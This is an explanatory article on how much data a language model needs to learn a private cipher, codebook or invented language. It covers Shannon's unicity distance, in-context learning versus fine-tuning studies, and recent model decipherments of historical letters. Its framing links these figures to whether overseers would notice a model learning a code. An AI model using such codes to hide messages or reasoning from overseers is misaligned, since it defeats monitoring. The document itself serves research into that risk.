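# How much data it takes to teach a language model a new private code

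## What a private code is and what counts as learning it

A private code is a cipher, invented language or other encoding whose rules a language model did not encounter in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. The examples below encode a sentence from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights," using a random letter substitution, a codebook that swaps whole words, and Kotava, an invented language with its own vocabulary and grammar.

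| Code | The sentence |
|---|---|
| Letter substitution | Qff wnzqe mtreoh qvt mjve bvtt qek tlnqf re kroerug qek vrowuh. |
| Codebook | Lamp river tickets under yellow seven piano Tuesday grass engine piano windows. |
| Kotava | Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf is miltaf gu bagaliuca is rokeem. |

The English original is the plaintext, and the coded forms are ciphertext. The Kotava version comes from *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of texts in 21 invented languages. Kotava has a public website, so a large model's training data may include a little of the language. A truly private language would look just as strange but would have no public website.

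The amount of data a model needs to learn such a code affects what models can pick up from the material people give them, and whether overseers would notice. A code that takes tens of thousands of paired sentences to teach leaves more evidence than one that takes a page.

### The key and the family

In the letter-substitution version, every *a* becomes *q* and every *n* becomes *e*. Someone who knows only that the method is letter substitution knows the family of codes but not the key. The key is the information that picks out one code from the family, in this case the full list of which letter stands for which. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations from which the key selects one. Letter substitution has 26! possible keys, one for every way of rearranging the alphabet.

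The key is usually what makes a code private, because models already know many cipher families and some famous keys. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, could without examples exactly restore 98% of texts from a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter three places, and 92% from Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. Both ciphers substitute letters using publicly known keys, so success on them is closer to recall than to learning a private code.

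In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) scrambled the letters of ten natural languages, using a different random key for each, and presented the results to models as newly discovered languages. They asked GPT-5.1 to guess the underlying language and the type of cipher, then undo the cipher. The text it recovered bore almost no relation to the original, so whatever it knew about substitution ciphers in general was not enough to work out a random key.

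A codebook has a much longer key than a letter substitution, with one entry for every word. (Cryptographers tend to use "code" for systems that replace words and "cipher" for those that replace letters, though the NSA says no sharp line separates the two in theory.) Both the letter substitution and the codebook are one-to-one (bijective), so anyone with the key can recover the original text exactly.

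Kotava fits this scheme less neatly. Its sentence has ten words and the English has twelve, so a word-for-word list could not produce it. A learner needs a dictionary and rules for building and ordering words, which together serve as the key. Some invented languages are only partly private. The same sentence in Interlingua begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere", which a reader of English or Spanish can nearly follow. Linguists call languages like Interlingua a posteriori because their vocabulary is adapted from natural languages, while Kotava is a priori because its vocabulary was made from scratch.

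### Learning from the prompt and learning by training

A model can learn a code by in-context learning, in which someone puts the teaching material into the prompt, the text the model receives along with a request. The material may be a dictionary, a grammar or a set of worked examples. Researchers call each worked example a shot, so a 20-shot prompt contains twenty. In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so the model loses the ability when the material is removed from the prompt.

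The alternative is fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further, changing its weights so that the new examples become more probable. The model then has the ability in every conversation, and nothing in the prompt has to reveal it. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares in-context learning to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one.

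Fine-tuning can update all of a model's weights, as Ghosh and colleagues did, or leave them frozen and train a small set of extra weights called a LoRA adapter. Jeong and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each invented language. Removing the adapter restores the original model, without the language.

### Why coded text is awkward to read

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens rather than individual letters. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which contains common words whole and fragments for building the rest. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which is split into O, str, ich and es.

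Letter substitution turns nearly every word into a rare string that the tokenizer has to split into fragments. "Human" is common enough to have its own token in many vocabularies, while "wnzqe" has to be built from fragments that rarely appear together in ordinary text. Using GPT-4's tokenizer, Maskey and colleagues found that texts averaging 96 tokens in English took 234 in Atbash and 238 in the Caesar cipher, about 2.4 times as many. The key also works on letters, but a model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to know how each fragment is spelled before it can apply the key.

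The codebook version escapes all this. Every token in "Lamp river tickets" is ordinary English, and only the company the words keep is odd.

How hard a code is depends on more than the length of its encoded text. Morse code took 6.9 times as many tokens as plain English, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored 96% of the Morse texts exactly. It restored none of the texts in the Bacon cipher, which writes each letter as a string of five As and Bs and took 7.9 times as many tokens as plain English. Maskey and colleagues attribute the difference to how often Morse appears in pretraining text. Ghosh and colleagues isolated the effect of familiarity better by keeping a grammar fixed and changing only its tokens. For Qwen-2.5-7B, in-context learning did worst with tokens that rarely occur in pretraining, while fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the change.

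### Four levels of mastery

"The model has learned the code" can mean that it can recognise the code, translate out of it, write in it, or do a task directly in it, such as answering a coded question. Studies usually test one or two of these abilities, and results on one poorly predict results on the others.

Recognition covers naming the type of code and telling a valid text from a faulty one. Ghosh and colleagues tested the second skill with formal languages, which are sets of meaningless strings generated by a grammar. One of their languages consists of strings of the digits 1 to 9. After a model had learned from some valid strings, they tested it on new valid strings and on invalid ones made by adding, deleting or replacing one token, and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. The score is the AUC, the probability that a valid string ranks above an invalid one, where 0.5 is chance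 and 1 is perfect.

Ranking is a better guide here than raw probability. As the models saw more examples, they assigned higher probability to both the valid strings and the near misses, so raw probability would have shown progress before the models could tell the two apart. But AUC depends on how subtle the faults are, because random strings are much easier to reject than strings with a single edit. Two AUC figures are comparable only if the faults were of the same kind.

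For translation the studies often use chrF++, a score from 0 to 100. It breaks the model's translation and a reference translation into runs of one to six characters and of one or two words, and then counts the overlap. Precision, P, is the share of the model's runs that occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's runs that the model reproduced. The score is

100 × 5PR / (4P + R),

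which gives recall more weight. With P at 0.6 and R at 0.4 the result is 43; swap them and it is 55.

That formula doesn't measure meaning, and in practice even useless translations score well above zero. Bafna and colleagues used chrF, an older version without the word runs. GPT-5.1 scored about 26 with English that had nothing to do with the original, because any two English texts look somewhat alike. It scored 42 with a dictionary, examples and grammar notes in the prompt, and 61 when the source text was not coded. Even the 42 overstates how good the translations were. On a stricter measure, in which another model lists the errors in each translation, only 11.9% of the translations made with all those materials scored above the worst possible mark.

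A model can recognize a code without being able to translate it, or the reverse. Maskey and colleagues asked models to name the cipher and to decrypt the text. When the prompt included nine worked examples, one for each cipher in the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall in naming ciphers (roughly, the share of texts it labelled correctly) rose from 39% to 66%, but the share it decrypted exactly stayed at 32%. In the deciphering test by Bafna and colleagues, GPT-5.1 mistook scrambled Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French for disguised English. It still reached a chrF of 36 when translating them into real English, because the prompt contained word meanings and examples.

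Writing in a code requires exact word forms, while a reader can often guess, and most models tested by Jeong and colleagues did worse at writing than at reading. Toki Pona, an invented language of around 130 words, was an exception. Two large commercial models averaged 52.1 on chrF++ when writing it and 34.5 when reading it. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of such a small vocabulary. It probably also makes accidental overlap with the reference text more likely. If so, some of the advantage comes from the scoring method and not from the models.

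Doing a task directly in the code is a separate skill. In *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) translated commonsense questions into Camlang, a language they invented, and supplied a grammar book and a dictionary. GPT-5 answered 98% of the questions correctly in English and 47% in Camlang. A single human participant with the same two books scored 87% in Camlang. Most of the correct answers from the models tested came from matching individual words, and only GPT-5 showed some grasp of the grammar.

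A model may have the information it needs and still fail to use it. On three sets of multiple-choice tasks in scrambled languages, Bafna and colleagues got the best results when the model translated each question into English and then answered it in English, although the prompt materials were the same with or without translation.

Task scores can also overstate what a model has learned. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) swapped tokens by a fixed one-to-one table, so that "school" might always become "apple", and asked models to classify the coded texts. With 60% of the vocabulary swapped and 20 examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative with 72.3% accuracy. In a control where each occurrence of a swapped token got a new random replacement, leaving no code to learn, the model still scored 64.7%. It could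 often infer the answer from the words left in plain English, so only the 7.6-point difference is evidence that it learned the code.

### What to count

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Any measurement of it depends on the level chosen, for the reasons above, and on the unit used to count the data.

Researchers measure the amount of data in different units. Shannon counted letters of ciphertext, Fang and colleagues count shots (from 5 to 50), and Ghosh and colleagues count strings (from 1 to 1,024). Jeong and colleagues describe their parallel corpora, which are sets of sentences paired with their translations, by the number of pairs, but plot their learning curves against training tokens, up to 1,048,576.

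These units can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. The sentence from the Universal Declaration, paired with its coded form, is one example, twelve English words and 51 letters. For the letter substitution, that pair reveals 18 of the 26 entries in the key. For the codebook, it reveals 11 entries out of many thousands. For Kotava, it gives nine distinct word forms and one instance of word order, but doesn't show which form matches which English word. A shot in the experiments by Fang and colleagues reveals even less about the key, because it contains only a coded text and the right answer, without the plaintext.

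Counts of training tokens have to be read just as carefully. Jeong and colleagues use each sentence pair twice, once in each direction, and count only the tokens that the model has to produce. Suppose a sentence takes 12 tokens in English and 25 in the invented language. The pair adds 37 tokens to the count, although the model processes at least 74. A different tokenizer would split the sentences differently and give a different total.

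Ghosh and colleagues let fine-tuning make up to 50 passes over its examples, or epochs, and kept the best result. The median best pass was between the seventh and the eighth for the Llama-2 models and the 37th for Llama-3. Going through 512 strings 37 times amounts to nearly 19,000 presentations, but still only 512 different strings. Repeating strings in the prompt made performance worse, since the copies took up room that new strings could have filled. The number of distinct examples is therefore the figure to use for estimating how much coded material must have existed, while the number of presentations is a better guide to how much computing the training took.

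## The least data that could be enough

No learner can get more information about a key from a set of examples than the examples contain. The size of the key therefore sets a minimum amount of data, which we can estimate with some arithmetic before training a model.

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so picking one key out of K equally likely keys takes log₂ K bits. A letter substitution has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, so picking one takes log₂ 26!, or about 88.4 bits. This is a small amount of information, and Shannon remarked that a person could memorise a key of this size in a few minutes.

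### When the learner sees both texts

When the examples show each plaintext letter next to its coded form, Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, calculates how much information each new letter gives. The first letter has 26 possible coded forms, so learning the right one gives log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits. The second has 25 left and gives 4.64 bits. The amounts shrink until the 25th letter, which gives one bit and settles the 26th by elimination. Repeated letters give no new information.

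The sentence from the Universal Declaration has 18 different letters, so by this count it supplies 73 of the 88 bits. It lacks c, j, k, p, v, w, x and z, which leaves 8!, or 40,320, possible keys.

How much text would show every letter? Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem, after the shopper who needs one of each coupon. Assume first that all letters are equally common and that each one is an independent random draw. When k letters are still missing, the next letter is new with probability k/26, so the average wait for a new one is 26/k letters. Adding up the waits gives

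26 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/26) ≈ 100 letters.

If letters are drawn uniformly at random, it takes about 100 on average to see all 26, and 26 of those draws are spent waiting for the last missing letter. Its entry in the key can be worked out by elimination, so about 74 letters are enough to determine the key.

English is much less even. The letter z makes up roughly 0.074% of ordinary text, so the average wait for a z is 1/0.00074, or about 1,350 letters. With j, q and x nearly as rare, seeing all 26 letters takes about 2,000 letters of text on average, and seeing any 25 of them takes a little under 1,000. (Real letters aren't independent draws, and an article about zebras would get there sooner.)

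But a learner hardly needs the rare letters to read. Together, j, q, x and z make up less than half a percent of English. A learner that only looks up pairs it has already seen could decode about 90% of the letters in a new text after 50 letters of paired text, 97% after 100 and 99% after 200. The Universal Declaration sentence alone covers 91%. Context helps fill the gaps. An English reader who has never seen the code for c can still make out "so_ial se_urity" and add c to the key.

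All these figures are for text that nobody chose to teach the code. A teacher can choose a sentence that contains every letter, such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which shows the whole key in 35 letters.

### When the learner sees only coded text

The predictability that lets a reader fill in "so_ial" can also let someone decipher a message without having any of the plaintext. Shannon used this predictability to estimate how much ciphertext is enough to leave only one sensible reading, a length he called the unicity distance.

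There are 26ᴺ possible strings of N letters, which is about 2 to the power 4.7N. Very few of them are English. A common estimate is that each letter of English carries only 1.5 bits of information, so about 2 to the power 1.5N strings make sense. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of the language. Decoding with a wrong key produces something like a random string, and a random string of N letters reads as English with a probability of one in 2 to the power 3.2N. With 2 to the power 88.4 keys to try, the expected number of wrong keys that produce readable English is

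2^(88.4 − 3.2N).

At 20 letters that is about 22 million keys. At 30 letters it is 0.005. It passes through one when 3.2N equals 88.4, so the unicity distance is

88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

Twenty-eight letters of ciphertext are enough to read the message, whereas paired text had to run to 74 letters or more to reveal the whole key. Twenty-eight letters of English contain only about 14 different letters, so a solver who reads the message correctly still doesn't know the other half of the key. The 22 million keys therefore overstate the ambiguity at 20 letters, because many of them differ only in letters that the message doesn't use and so produce the same reading.

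The figure of 28 letters is uncertain. Shannon put the redundancy of English at 0.7 decimal digits (2.3 bits) per letter, which would give 38 letters. His introduction gives "about 30" only because it takes log₁₀ 26! to be about 20. A preface to an earlier version of the work, published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, corrects that logarithm to about 27. After allowing for the unused part of the key, Shannon settled on about 27 letters. He reported that cryptograms of 30 letters nearly always have one solution, while at 20 letters it is usually easy to find several.

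Lin checked the formula against passages from six novels, counting how often a coded passage could match only one passage in the collection. More than 99% had a single match at 18 letters, ten fewer than the formula gives. The test is easier than real decipherment, since the solver knows the answer comes from one of six books. But simple models built from public tables of English letter sequences predicted the results much better than the formula, which suggests that the formula may overestimate how many letters are needed for English more generally. One likely reason is that it assumes all meaningful texts of a given length are equally probable. In *Theoretical Security*, Pommerening calls this assumption clearly false for short texts in a natural language.

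Unicity distance also assumes a solver with unlimited computing power. Shannon calculated that a machine trying a million keys a second would take trillions of years to find the right one. Practical solvers test part of the key at a time. Shannon estimated that counting how often each symbol occurs in 200 letters of ciphertext removes about 40 of the key's 88 bits of uncertainty, because the most common symbols almost certainly stand for letters such as e and t. Solving takes the most work when the ciphertext is barely longer than the unicity distance, and the work falls quickly as the text gets longer. Extra data can therefore partly make up for a learner's limited computing power.

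The other large assumption is that the solver knows the source language and can recognise it. A solver who doesn't know which of several languages or cipher families is in use needs only a little more text, because the choice becomes part of the key. A thousand equally likely candidates with keys of similar size add 10 bits to the key, which requires about three more letters of text. A new language such as Kotava has regularities of its own, but a solver who doesn't know them in advance can't tell a right reading from a wrong one, and the formula gives no estimate of how much text is needed. In the extreme case of a language whose letters are all equally likely and independent of each other, Shannon showed that no amount of ciphertext leads to a unique solution.

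### Codebooks and rare words

A codebook that shuffles 10,000 words has 10,000! possible keys. The logarithm is about 118,000 bits, more than 1,300 times the letter key.

If all 10,000 words were equally common, seeing each one at least once would take about 98,000 words of paired text on average, by the coupon-collector sum. But word frequencies are even more uneven than letter frequencies. They roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. In a 10,000-word codebook, the most common word would then make up 10% of running text and the top hundred words 53%, while the rarer half would make up only 7%. The rarest word would appear about once in 98,000 words, and seeing every word at least once would take roughly 740,000 words on average.

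The same assumptions show how far a learner gets with less. As before, it only looks up entries that it has already seen.

| Words of paired text | Codebook entries seen | Share of words in a new text it can decode |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 510 | 59% |
| 10,000 | about 2,800 | 82% |
| 100,000 | about 8,600 | 98% |

At twelve words to a sentence, 10,000 words is about 830 sentence pairs. Getting from 82% to 98% takes ten times as many pairs, and nearly all of the additional text repeats words the learner already knows. A dictionary avoids this repetition, since it can give the whole key in 10,000 lines.

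Shannon applied his formula to ciphers and explicitly excluded codes, so it gives only a rough estimate of how much ciphertext is needed to work out a codebook without any plaintext. At 1.5 bits per letter, an English word of four or five letters carries about 7 bits, while a free choice among 10,000 words would carry 13.3. The difference is about 6 bits of redundancy per word, and dividing the key's size in bits by this gives roughly 19,000 words of ciphertext. The true figure is probably lower, because a text of that length uses only part of the codebook.

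### How a grammar shortens the key

A learner who knows 2,000 nouns, 500 verbs and one rule about their order can read all 2,000 × 500 × 2,000, or two billion, sentences of the form "noun verb noun". Nobody could learn a language by memorizing whole sentences. Regular endings also reduce how much there is to learn. If every noun has a singular and a plural in each of six cases, the 2,000 nouns have 24,000 forms, but in a perfectly regular language a learner needs to know only 2,000 stems and 12 endings.

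Word-order rules take few bits to specify. The grammar notes that Bafna and colleagues gave to models described each language with eight main word-order features and some comments on its type. If each feature had four equally likely settings, all eight would take 16 bits, while a single entry in the 10,000-word codebook can take 13 bits.

A regular plural ending may occur in almost every sentence, and a learner who has worked it out from a handful of nouns can apply it to the rest. An irregular plural is more like a codebook entry, because the learner has to see that particular word to learn its plural. So for a regular language, most of the data is probably needed for vocabulary.

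These counts are still optimistic. A translated sentence doesn't mark which part of a word is the ending, so the learner may need several sentences to work out what one labelled example would show. Some codes that chain several simple steps are also hard to learn from examples, even though their keys are short.

### Enough information and enough data

A model can learn a code from close to the minimum data if it was trained on exactly that kind of code. Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, trained a small transformer (the kind of network that language models use) from scratch on letter substitution. Each prompt alternated coded letters with their plaintext, and the model had to supply the plaintext for the next coded letter. The key changed with every prompt, so the model couldn't rely on memorised keys. On new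 keys, its accuracy rose about as fast as that of a lookup table that stores every pair in the prompt. The model was also slightly more accurate than a version of the table that guesses unseen letters from their frequency in English.

That model needed very little data for each new key, but only after training on more than 250,000 prompts with other keys, which in effect taught it the family of codes first. It also received one token per letter, so it avoided the spelling problem that ordinary language models face. It needed more examples to reach the same accuracy when the researchers replaced English with random letters. Even a perfect lookup table should need somewhat more examples in that case, because English repeats its common letters, so a few early pairs cover much of the text.

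GPT-5.1 failed to undo the ciphers in the study by Bafna and colleagues, even though it almost certainly had enough information. The ciphers replaced vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants, which cuts the key to about 72 bits for a plain 26-letter alphabet with five vowels. For a language as redundant as English, the formula then gives a unicity distance of 23 letters. The main test set consists of whole paragraphs, and the model also had step-by-step instructions. Newer models have since solved dozens of historical ciphers.

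The key was about the same size in both studies, so its size can't explain why one model got close to the minimum and the other didn't. What a model already knows and how well it can use the examples matter too, and neither can be calculated from the key. Researchers have to measure them by giving models more and more examples and recording when performance improves.

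## Learning a cipher from examples in the prompt

The simplest experiment is to put more and more coded examples into a prompt and watch the model's score. But some of that score can come from words left in plain English. Fang and colleagues tested models on film reviews such as this one, which has the label "negative":

> been sc Mil Swift the Inch for pen Venezuela Moody

The original text is "been sent back to the tailor for some major alterations", so the cipher left three of the ten words in English. Extra examples help a model guess the label from those words, if only by showing that the answer should be "positive" or "negative". A score that rises with the number of examples is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the cipher.

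Earlier researchers had tried to avoid this problem by replacing the labels with meaningless symbols, but they left the texts in plain English, so a model could still recognise the task.

### A control with nothing to learn

Fang and colleagues coded the texts but not the labels, so that "Swift" always stands for "to" and "Venezuela" always stands for "major". They measured learning as the difference in accuracy between this code and a control that replaces the same tokens at random, which leaves no code to learn.

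The prompts contained no instructions. The researchers swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency, because models handle common tokens better than rare ones. For each test, they chose examples that together covered as many of the coded tokens in the test text as possible. When they drew examples at random instead, the trends were similar but less steady. A model that came across coded reviews by chance would therefore probably need more examples than the models in the main results did.

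These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews of beauty products, with 60% of the vocabulary swapped:

| Shots | Accuracy with the code | Accuracy with the control | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.8% | 63.1% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 67.6% | 61.8% | 5.8 |
| 15 | 74.5% | 68.1% | 6.4 |
| 20 | 72.3% | 64.7% | 7.6 |
| 25 | 72.6% | 64.8% | 7.8 |
| 50 | 82.6% | 72.5% | 10.1 |

Between 5 and 50 shots, accuracy rose by 14.8 points on the coded reviews and by 9.4 points on the control, so nearly two thirds of the improvement had nothing to do with the code. The rest looks like learning, and it hadn't levelled off at 50 shots.

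The gap did not grow steadily in every model. In a version of the same model trained further to follow instructions, it was 5.3 points at 5 shots and 5.6 at 50, and smaller in between. A version of Llama with nearly nine times as many parameters had gaps about the same size as the 8B model's.

The gap also depends on the task. With 20 shots, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had these gaps:

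| Dataset and task | Vocabulary swapped | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | OLMo | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive or negative? | 50% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Amazon: is a product review positive or negative? | 60% | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag: which of four endings fits? | 30% | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande: which of two nouns fills the blank? | 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

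OLMo and Gemma 2 gained essentially nothing from the code on the last two tasks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag was about 26%, and guessing gives 25%, so its result there can't show whether it learned the code. Gemma 2 did better than chance on both tasks and still gained nothing. On WinoGrande the researchers swapped only a tenth of the vocabulary, which left little code to learn and little to gain from learning it.

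For Llama on the Amazon reviews, the gap was largest with 40 to 60% of the vocabulary swapped and shrank above about 70%. The model probably needs readable words around the coded ones to work out what they mean. If so, this kind of experiment can't measure how many labelled examples it would take to learn a code that leaves nothing in English.

### What the model may have learned

A real gap still doesn't show that the model can translate the code. In one set of coded Amazon reviews, "instance" stands for "disappointed". After a few negative reviews containing "instance", a model could treat that word as a sign of a negative review without connecting it to "disappointed". It would have learned something useful about the code, but in a way closer to memorising a list of good and bad words than to translating.

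Fang and colleagues looked for signs of translation in the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B. They used the Logit Lens, which converts the model's internal state partway through its layers into a ranking of possible next tokens. They replaced 30 common nouns, verbs and adjectives with 30 others and gave the model 15 examples containing each substitute. Just before each coded word, they checked whether the model ranked the original or its substitute higher.

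The original ranked higher at the first few occurrences, as expected in ordinary English, but after more occurrences the substitute overtook it in the deeper layers. The control showed no clear trend. The researchers consider this weak evidence that the model was starting to understand the cipher.

Repetition alone could also explain the result. The coded prompt repeats each substitute many times and never contains the original, and language models tend to raise the probability of words that a prompt keeps repeating. No single replacement recurs that often in the control, so the comparison does not show whether the model has learned the code or only favors words that are common in the prompt.

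### When the model already knows the kind of cipher

Korrapati and colleagues avoided the problem of leftover English by coding every letter. Their transformer did about as well as a lookup table on new keys. It has 9.5 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

The model stayed close to the table even on random letters, where knowing English doesn't help. All its training text was English, so it must have learned to use the pairs in the prompt and not just to guess likely letters.

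Training could teach the model the rules that all keys in the family share. Each coded letter stands for one plaintext letter, the pairing holds throughout the prompt, and the answer comes right after the coded letter. A model that knows these rules can handle a new key by finding the previous place where a coded letter appeared and copying the plaintext letter that follows it. Learning to do this took 20,000 training steps of 64 prompts each, or about 1.3 million prompts.

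Korrapati and colleagues tested how much it matters if a new code falls slightly outside the family. They used the Vigenère cipher, which shifts letters along the alphabet by amounts that a keyword sets. With the keyword "cab", the first letter moves two places, the second stays where it is, the third moves one place, and the pattern repeats. The same plaintext letter can therefore be coded differently depending on its position.

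A model trained only on 32-letter keywords decoded text perfectly with new keywords after 32 pairs of letters, as soon as every shift had appeared. With fewer pairs, it decoded English better than simple decoders that were given the keyword's length. This advantage disappeared on random letters, so the model seems to have used the frequency of letters in English.

The researchers then tested the same model on shorter keywords. It needed 32 pairs for 16-letter keywords, twice as many as necessary, and stayed near chance on 20-letter keywords however many pairs the prompt contained. The model probably looks back 32 places to find each shift. This works for a 16-letter keyword, because two repetitions take up exactly 32 places, but it gives the wrong shift for a 20-letter keyword.

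Training on a mixture of key lengths, from 4 to 32 letters, only partly fixed this. Accuracy levelled off at around 70%, even with 1,535 pairs in the prompt, while a program that tried every length was perfect after 32 pairs. Not knowing which of the 29 lengths is in use adds less than five bits to a key that can run to 150 bits, so in principle about one more pair should be enough to make up for it, but 1,500 more were not enough for this model. Korrapati and colleagues suggest that a larger model or more training might do better.

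### General-purpose models with three examples

A general-purpose model has usually had no special training on the code it is given, though pretraining may have covered related ones. Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested 18 such models on 2,358 problems in *CipherBank*. Each prompt gave three plaintexts with their coded forms, and a fourth coded text to decode. Six of the nine ciphers were standard, such as Atbash, Vigenère and reversing the text, and the researchers designed the other three.

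Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored 45.1% of the texts exactly, and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, restored 40.6%. Eleven other models scored below 10%. These models are old, but their failures are useful because a shortage of data can't explain them. The plaintexts averaged 134 characters, so three pairs contained about 400 characters of plaintext. For a fixed letter substitution, a lookup table built from 200 letters can decode about 99% of new text. Llama 3.1 70B restored 0.4% of the texts in Atbash, which is a cipher of this kind.

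Telling the models which cipher was in use raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by 31.8 points and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5.3. DeepSeek-R1 evidently could apply many of these ciphers but had trouble identifying them from the examples. Some of its improvement is probably recall, since Atbash has only one key and naming the cipher reveals that key.

Models also filled gaps by guessing, even with the coded text in the prompt. Li and colleagues often found synonyms of the right word in the answers, a mistake that letter-by-letter decoding would not produce. When they added noise to 40 very predictable texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 25.1%. Much of its accuracy on the original texts must therefore have depended on their being easy to guess.

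Li and colleagues' claim that most models have a "length bias" that people don't share is less convincing. Most models did worse on longer texts, but a single wrong letter fails the whole text, so longer texts should score lower anyway. OpenAI's o1-mini restored 33.8% of the short texts, which averaged 70 characters, and 17.4% of the long ones, which averaged 182. If every character carried the same independent risk of error, it should have restored only about 6% of the long ones.

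### Solving a cipher with no examples

When there are no pairs, only ciphertext, conventional programs search for the key. They start with a guess, change a few entries, and keep the changes if the decoded text looks more like the target language.

Kambhatla, Born and Sarkar (2023) trained a transformer to produce the plaintext directly. They first rewrote every ciphertext to record where symbols repeat instead of which symbols they are. In a simple substitution, "all" and its coded form "qff" have the same pattern, two different symbols followed by a repeat of the second. The rewriting therefore removes much of the difference between texts encoded with different keys. They generated their training texts with random keys, so this model too learned a family of ciphers in advance. It learned homophonic ciphers, a harder family that gives common letters several coded forms to disguise how often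 they occur. *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment* (2026) describes similar experiments with an older type of neural network and ciphertexts made from English and Swedish writing from 1500 to 1899.

General-purpose models were still struggling with much easier puzzles in 2025. *ALICE* (2025), which presents a neural network for substitution ciphers, includes two failed attempts by ChatGPT-5 at ordinary cryptograms. In one, the model produced a made-up word that didn't fit the coded letters, and in the other it ran for a long time and gave no answer. Two examples are too few to estimate a failure rate, but GPT-5.1 did no better in the larger test by Bafna and colleagues. The model often ignored the cipher and translated the word meanings in the prompt back into the language it had guessed.

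The next models did better. In *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to transcribe and decipher old postcards, most of them written in simple substitution ciphers. They judged it could do most of the work acceptably. Their examples are cards they selected as typical, which are weaker evidence than a score on a random sample.

In the autumn of 2026, people with access to the newest models began solving ciphers that no one else had solved. Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an image of a coded letter from 1809, which Napoleon's stepson had sent on the emperor's orders to a marshal stationed on the Adriatic. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the model solved it in six hours from a single prompt. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in The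 Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) that AI had solved most of the list since mid-September.

The blog post *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) reports another of these solutions. The message was encrypted with ADFGVX, a cipher that arranges letters and digits in a grid and replaces each with two letters that give its row and column. With the keyword HOUSE, "prinz" becomes FX GD DX FV VD. The cipher then shuffles those letters using a second key. The post also links to a public list of known ADFGVX keys, so a solver may not always have to work one out.

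The solutions are probably sound. Church told Live Science that a wrong key had essentially no chance of producing coherent text that fitted the history. This is Shannon's argument about unicity distance in everyday terms. It holds when the ciphertext is much longer than that distance, as the letter's two dozen lines probably are.

It is harder to say how much data the models needed, because nobody tested GPT-6 Astra on shorter and shorter pieces of the letter until it failed, and people are more likely to publicise a solution than a failed attempt. The models also had far more time than those in the prompt experiments, where Llama had to label each coded review straight away. The historian Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, argues that current models do best on problems where they can write custom code and where the answer can be clearly proved or disproved.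 Ciphers meet both conditions, since a model can write a program to search for the key and check whether the result makes sense.

So a model with enough ciphertext and several hours can now read a private message encrypted with a random key. Reading the code fluently is a different ability, which would let a model answer a coded question without first breaking the cipher. More computing time can't make up for ciphertext that is too short to have only one solution. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data.

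## Learning an invented language from the prompt

Someone can teach a model an invented language by putting a dictionary, a grammar or some translated sentences in the prompt. *Machine Translation from One Book*, a benchmark published in 2023 by Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, tests how well models can translate using such materials.

### One book about Kalamang

The benchmark tests how well models translate between English and Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea. *Cartridges* (2025) reports that Kalamang has virtually no presence on the web. The prompt can include a linguist's grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 translated sentences. The first results suggested that a model could learn to translate from a grammar book.

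But the book also contains more than 1,200 translated example sentences, and a model could copy from those without following any of the explanations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two. They took the translated sentences and word pairs out of the book and gave the two parts, separately and together, to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The scores are chrF++:

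| Material in the prompt | Length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Sentence pairs from the book, word list and 400 more pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
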